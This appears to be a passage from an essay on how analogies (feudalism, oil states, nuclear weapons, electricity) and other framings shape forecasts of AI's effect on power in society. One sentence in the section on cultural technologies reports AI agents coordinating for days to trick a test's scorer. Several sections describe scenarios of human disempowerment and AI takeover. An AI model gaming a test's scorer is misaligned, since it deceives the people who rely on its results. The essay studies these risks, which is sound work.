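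Another test is to point out a difference between the source and AI and see whose forecasts change. Some participants could read that medieval lords needed peasants' labour, whereas owners of AI may not need anyone's, which should make them less confident that dependence will fade as serfdom did. Others would read an irrelevant difference, such as that lords lived in castles. A reasonable forecaster should respond more to the point about labour. If people who read the feudal text respond equally to both differences, or to neither, while people in the no-analogy group respond to the one about labour, reading the feudal text has probably stopped people from using relevant evidence. The comparison with the no-analogy group is essential because someone who had already thought about labour would have no reason to change their forecast. Ball's list of differences between Korea and Vietnam didn't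 change his colleagues' minds, but nobody knows how colleagues who had never thought of Korea would have reacted.

People may also carry over features of an analogy that none of the facts support. The survey could ask how likely it is that AI owners will pass their position to their children, that a ruler with AI will impose a single ideology, or that most AI companies will go out of business. If the feudal text raises only the estimate for inheritance, its readers have taken that expectation from the analogy rather than the evidence. Researchers could also count references to serfs, tyrants or predators in participants' writing, much as Hou and colleagues had a language model count human-like descriptions of a chatbot in what participants wrote before and after reading. People can borrow a word without borrowing the belief, so the probabilities should carry more weight.

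Participants could also explain each forecast in a few sentences. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations from the forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015. A score combining these patterns correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season.

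Using an analogy made almost no difference to accuracy once Karvetski and colleagues accounted for the other patterns. Its coefficient was 0.001 for single forecasts and 0.012 for forecasters. For forecasters, oversimplifying had a coefficient of −0.043 and ignoring past cases −0.032. For single forecasts, extreme confidence had the most negative coefficient, at −0.024. A researcher reading the feudal group's explanations should therefore worry less about the word "lord" than about readers who reduce everything to ownership and are certain of their conclusion.

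These are correlations, and they come from geopolitical questions that resolved within months. Most of the analogies were to other events, which are much smaller in scope than a whole social order. The scores were also better at identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones, so an explanation without obvious faults is only weak evidence of a good forecast.

### What would clear the analogies

To show that an analogy has hardly any influence, researchers should choose in advance the largest effect they would regard as trivial, then show that the true effect is smaller. Failing to find a difference would not be enough, because a small study can miss a real effect. A threshold of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 430 people per group, and 0.1 requires about 1,700. The one-sided arguments would also have to change people's forecasts, since otherwise the survey may not have been sensitive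 enough to detect an effect.

The analogies could also influence forecasts without misleading people. Readers given the feudal analogy might give different probabilities from the no-analogy group but score at least as well over many unrelated events, with totals no further from 1 and a normal response to the point about labour. That would be a better result for the analogies than no effect, because it would suggest that they help people think. If the single-analogy groups did badly and the group that read all three did well, the problem would be relying on one analogy, and the remedy would be to offer more.

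The results would apply only to a text that people read once. Most participants in the no-analogy group will have seen *The Terminator* or something like it, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more analogy on people who already know several. It would also provide little evidence about people like Dean or Varoufakis, who have spent years with an analogy and whose reputations are tied to it. Recruiting commentators and AI researchers as well as the public would help, though it would be hard to find 392 of them per group.

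No study of this kind can show which template is right about 2050. Feudal dependence might take decades to form, and the largest owners' share of computing power could fall until 2030 and then rise for the rest of the century. Readers who relied on the feudal template would then score badly on the early questions despite being right about the long term. Readers who expected competition could score well early and still be wrong about 2050 if competition stays fierce only while investors are willing to lose money. Only untested theories connect the indicators to the society that eventually forms, and a widely believed forecast might also provoke laws that prevent it from coming true. Researchers could still record people's probabilities for 2050 for others to score later, but there would be only one outcome to score them against.

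## Other ways to frame the question

Forecasters who distrust analogies with lords, despots and ecosystems can frame the question in other ways. Some compare AI to nuclear weapons, electricity or oil instead. Others trace a mechanism, compare several futures, or start with a desirable future and work backwards. The same three questions apply to each approach: what it implies about the form of society, what it leaves out of view, and whether any evidence shows that it improves forecasts. On the third question, the people who propose these framings support them with arguments and examples, but none of them compares the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the framing. Some of the framings would be easier to check than others.

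### A catalogue of 55 analogies

Matthijs Maas compiled the Institute for Law & AI's list of 55 analogies for AI in 2023 and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Most describe the machine itself, for example as a brain, a black box or a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without understanding them. Only a few imply anything about who would hold power, and those conflict, since one presents AI as a tool for concentrating power and another as a tool for resisting it.

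Analogies for data have more implications for how society is organised than most analogies for AI itself. Maas describes four. If data is oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it. If it is labour, it belongs to the people who produce it. If it is a public utility, the public should invest in it and appoint trustees. If it is sunlight, everyone should share it and individual privacy counts for less. Each analogy implies a different view of who ought to own data, but that is a poor guide to who will own it.

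Maas also suggests judging an analogy by asking which features it emphasises, which it hides, what other analogies someone could have chosen, and what kind of regulation it favours. These questions would expose many bad comparisons, but he wrote them for policymakers. A forecaster would have to add questions about how the source case turned out and how often similar cases turned out the same way.

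### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They use that history in so many ways that "the nuclear analogy" isn't a single forecast. Some study the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. Others study safety rules for nuclear power stations. One group adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on each other's AI infrastructure deters rival states from seeking dominance.

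When these works imply a kind of society, it is usually an order among states. A few AI powers might restrain one another while other countries accept limits in return for benefits, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Or an international body might control the most dangerous work, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The nuclear comparison offers little guidance about power within a country, because Britain, the Soviet Union and China all had nuclear weapons by 1964 under very different governments.

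Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to detect than uranium. People also don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies aren't very similar. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, helps them avoid policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals seem worth discussing.

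This is convincing for concepts and proposals, since an idea can be useful wherever it came from, but less convincing for warnings. Several researchers think the Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. That is a warning for AI only if today's rivals would see a similar plan that way. Warnings therefore also depend on structural similarity, at least in the part that caused the failure.

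Combining analogies can help. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and co-authors that combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In it, investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Someone thinking only of warheads might miss this, because Cold War governments weren't racing to bring a product to market. Nuclear history is a poor basis for estimating probabilities, though, because it is only one case, and nobody can say how often the world would have avoided nuclear war if history were rerun.

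### Electricity and the printing press

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it and its effects will take decades to spread. The spread will be slow, they argue, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

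Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, which would leave workers with something to bargain over. But their comparison with electricity is a better guide to the speed of change than to who will hold power, because even an entirely normal technology can fit several forms of society. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry in the United States, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break such companies up. In the Soviet Union, electrification was a state project under a dictatorship.

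The comparison may also hide a gradual loss of control. A manager who approves every recommendation an AI makes is supervising it only in name. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about adoption, so fast progress on benchmarks wouldn't refute it. Better evidence against it would be large organisations handing important decisions to AI within a few years, with nobody able to reverse those decisions.

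*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and rejects the view that they are intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the article, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass between minds, as writing, printing and sound recording did. He considers language models a new form of information retrieval.

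The article's list of similar technologies also includes markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. These distribute power in very different ways, so the comparison doesn't imply any one form of society, and Farrell and colleagues treat the effects of large models as a separate question. The comparison does draw attention to a power that robot films leave out, the power to decide how a society sorts and summarises what it knows.

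In a post reprinted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell writes that this framing "pushes Singularity thinking to one side", meaning the idea that machines will improve themselves beyond human control. Farrell and Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A forecaster who accepts this may give too little weight to what AI systems do when nobody is directing each step. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated for days to trick a test's scorer, which is a reason for caution, although it doesn't show that they had lasting motives of their own.

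Bureaucracies are a strange comparison for anyone who wants to rule out agency in AI, because organisations do act, sometimes against the wishes of the people who set them up. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also compares AI with institutions, but concludes that some AI systems are a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The two groups start from similar analogies and reach nearly opposite views of what AI is. We can therefore infer little about a forecast from its comparison of AI with an institution unless the forecaster says which features of institutions carry over.

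### States that live on oil

The comparison with resource-rich states predicts what kind of society AI will bring more clearly than the other analogies do. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. These states often do less to improve ordinary people's lives than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI would have similar incentives, because they wouldn't need people for revenue.

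To illustrate the incentive, suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from people's work and 10% from AI. A general strike that halves what people earn would cut its revenue by 45%. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cut it by 5%.

The same comparison can mislead people who don't check the facts behind it. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, says most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for at least Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give citizens public jobs and free health care. The main thing Saudi citizens lack is a say in how their country is run. Someone who starts from the paper's claim would forecast poverty, while the history of the Gulf states suggests that people could have a comfortable income but no meaningful vote.

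Researchers can study oil states statistically, which gives them an advantage over feudal societies as a source of analogies, but the studies don't all agree. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy around 1980, after many governments had taken over oil fields from foreign companies and started collecting most of the profits.

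If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the income matters as well as how large it is. A government that barely taxes AI companies would not be in the position of the Saudi monarchy. The companies might gain the power instead, which would make the forecast more like the feudal one.

Institutions matter too. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. *The artefact of the Natural Resources Curse* (2019) argues that the curse occurs only where leaders lack the will and ability to resist pressure groups. This explanation is hard to use in a forecast unless someone can identify such leaders before seeing how their countries turn out. The date a country became democratic is easier to observe. By that standard, an established democracy that grows rich from AI might turn out more like Norway than Saudi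 Arabia, but Norway's government has continued to need its citizens' work.

### Following a mechanism

Some forecasters try to reason without an analogy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. If AI does most of the work, institutions no longer need people's labour and thought, and people's deliberate influence over them weakens.

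This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Attempts to protect people in one area can also weaken them in another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people come to rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be prosperous and still vote, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and to write and explain the laws. In the more extreme one, people can't afford land or energy because AI systems make more profitable use of them. Neither outcome requires a lord or a despot, and possibly nobody is in charge. Their account is close to the ecosystem forecast in which competition selects for AI that people don't control, but it gives more detail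 about how ordinary institutions would change.

Kulveit and colleagues still use analogies in their argument. They compare people who have lost economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm, and human culture in an AI-dominated world to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which have new means of expression but are marginal within modern states. They also cite rentier states as an example and treat ideas as variants that compete for human hosts, much as organisms compete in nature.

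Removing the comparisons in *Gradual Disempowerment* one at a time shows how much its argument depends on each. The argument would lose nothing without the cattle. Rentier states are harder to remove, because Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has ever seen institutions that don't depend on people at all, and oil states are among the closest cases on record. Without its biological model, the argument about culture would have to be rebuilt almost entirely. So *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on analogy, though less visibly than the feudal forecasts do. It also usually states which relation it is carrying over, which makes the analogy easier to challenge.

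Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such forecasts leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but little that would slow it, and expect much the same outcome everywhere despite the differences between American, European and Chinese institutions. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause before any such AI exists.

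The objection is fair about the range of outcomes. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that competition would displace those who resist. Jedlička's examples don't refute this, because they show that people resist but don't show whether resistance changes who ends up with power. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived.

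A mechanism gives a forecaster more to check than a template does. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. A mechanism also lets people assign a probability to each step. If an argument needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 33% chance of being right.

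### Sets of scenarios

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with very advanced AI. In one, property rights keep the peace between people and machines. In another, an AI dictator runs society by strict rules that most people accept. In a third, a "zookeeper" AI keeps a few humans alive, and in a fourth, called "1984," a surveillance state prevents anyone from building superintelligent AI. Readers of the list are less likely to assume that AI must lead either to a catastrophe like the one in *The Terminator* or to a society much like today's.

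Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* (2023) is shorter and works more like a decision tree. If progress stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If AI changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution, the result is either "Futurama", which is mostly good, or "AI-Dystopia", which has more surveillance and a tiny rich elite. If civilisation changes beyond recognition, people either live in the wonderful "Singularia" or die in "Paperclipalypse". "Futurama" is also a television cartoon, and "Paperclipalypse" refers to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. The names are memorable, but they may lead readers to expect things that the definitions don't support.

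Both sets make people consider more futures than a single template would, but they miss some of the differences that matter most to the form society takes. One of Tegmark's scenarios is an "enslaved god", a superintelligent AI that humans confine and use. Those humans could be an elected parliament, a company's board or one general, so the scenario covers both democracy and dictatorship. Aaronson and Barak's middle branch has the opposite problem because it separates good futures from bad ones, when the same AI could make life better in one country and worse in another, or enrich most people while taking away their influence.

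The number of possible mixed outcomes grows quickly as a forecaster asks more questions. Suppose the forecaster asks three yes-or-no questions: whether a few companies own most AI, whether elections still decide who governs, and whether employers still need most people's work. The answers can combine into eight futures, and different countries could end up in different ones.

People also tend to forget what a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a category for "all other problems". Some people got a version that left out several major causes. They put only about 14% of failures in the "other" category, when it should have been about 47% based on the answers of people who saw the full diagram. This is an inference, but if people read scenario sets the same way, adding "none of these" to a list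 of five worlds would help less than it should.

### Working back from a wanted future

*Backcasting* starts with a desirable future and asks what could have led to it. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress.

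The organisers gave each of two groups a future set in 2045. In "Rising Choir", an open-source AI tool collects public opinion and lets billions of people take part in decisions, from local matters to international treaties. In "The Singularis", AI systems manage resources, people with and without cybernetic enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group had to imagine that in 2045 it had written a best-selling book about how its future came about, and a journalist interviewed the group's representative about it.

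Participants in both groups spent much of the morning disputing their scenario's assumptions. Over lunch, they heard three historical case studies about machines that replaced workers, investment booms and crashes, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. They then revised their stories. In the afternoon, the Rising Choir group discussed how 20th-century institutions might need to change, and the Singularis group discussed how regulators could keep up with new technology.

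Lempert and colleagues think the history broadened people's imagination and made the discussion more realistic. It may have, but no comparison group reconvened after lunch without hearing any history. People who have spent a morning criticising a scenario might move on to broader questions anyway. Lempert and colleagues recommend designing future workshops to measure the benefit of adding history.

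Even a successful workshop would not show that its future was likely. In Rising Choir, the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045, which requires growth of about 15% a year from 2024. At 3% a year, closer to recent experience, the economy wouldn't double. Participants doubted the twentyfold figure, but backcasting starts by assuming that the future arrives, and nobody states a probability that such doubts could lower.

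Lempert and colleagues accept this and say the method is meant to guide choices. They worry that asking what is most likely to happen distracts people from asking what they want and how to get it. Backcasting also supplies a detailed picture of how people might share power in a good future with AI, which the Budapest students lacked. A forecaster could take the scenario from a workshop like this one and estimate its probability separately, preferably with people who hadn't defended it at the workshop.

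### The case for keeping analogies

All of these alternatives still rely on some comparison. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors complain of an "analogy trap", in which regulators treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and end up with conflicting rules. Yet they call AI a gorilla that everyone in the room ignores, and borrow the separation of powers from constitutional law as a way to restrain it. They also concede that reasoning by analogy is a normal way for institutions to learn.

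Definitions that look neutral can also contain comparisons. Maas cites research finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by how closely its performance resembles a human's. The second definition already makes it easier for people to think of AI as a rival person.

Defenders of analogy can therefore argue that nobody can picture an unfamiliar social order without borrowing from a familiar one, though the strongest form of this claim probably goes too far. For example, the argument that a ruler with obedient machines needs fewer supporters doesn't depend on resembling any particular regime. But people learned that rulers need supporters by studying real regimes, and someone has to judge whether the lesson still applies when the supporters are machines. History is also only one kind of evidence, and *The California Report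 on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends using historical cases alongside modelling, simulations and tests of AI systems.

If people will use analogies anyway, the practical question is which ones to use and how many. It helps to choose analogies that differ on a specific relation. The table compares four by what the weaker side could withhold from the stronger. The last column is an inference about people whose work AI can do.

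| Source | What the weaker side could withhold | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Serfs and lords | Labour | People lose their main bargaining tool |
| Citizens of oil states | Loyalty, more than labour or taxes | People may get an income but little say |
| Workers in newly electrified factories | Labour, often through unions | People move to new tasks and keep bargaining |
| States without nuclear weapons | Their agreement not to build any | People trade restraint for a share of the benefits |

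A forecaster who knew only the case of the factory workers might assume that people would still have labour to withhold. Comparing all four cases reveals that assumption and raises the question of what else people could refuse to give the owners of AI. They could withhold votes, data, spending or obedience, and each could matter more in some countries than in others.

Experts who thought of several analogies forecast better in the accuracy tests, though they may simply have known more. Extra analogies are unlikely to help much if they repeat the same relation. If someone compares AI owners with feudal lords, railway barons and oil sheikhs, all three comparisons involve a few people controlling something that everyone else needs. A fourth case in which control passed to the public, or in which the thing became so cheap that owning it gave nobody much power, would add more than a dozen more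 examples of the same relation.
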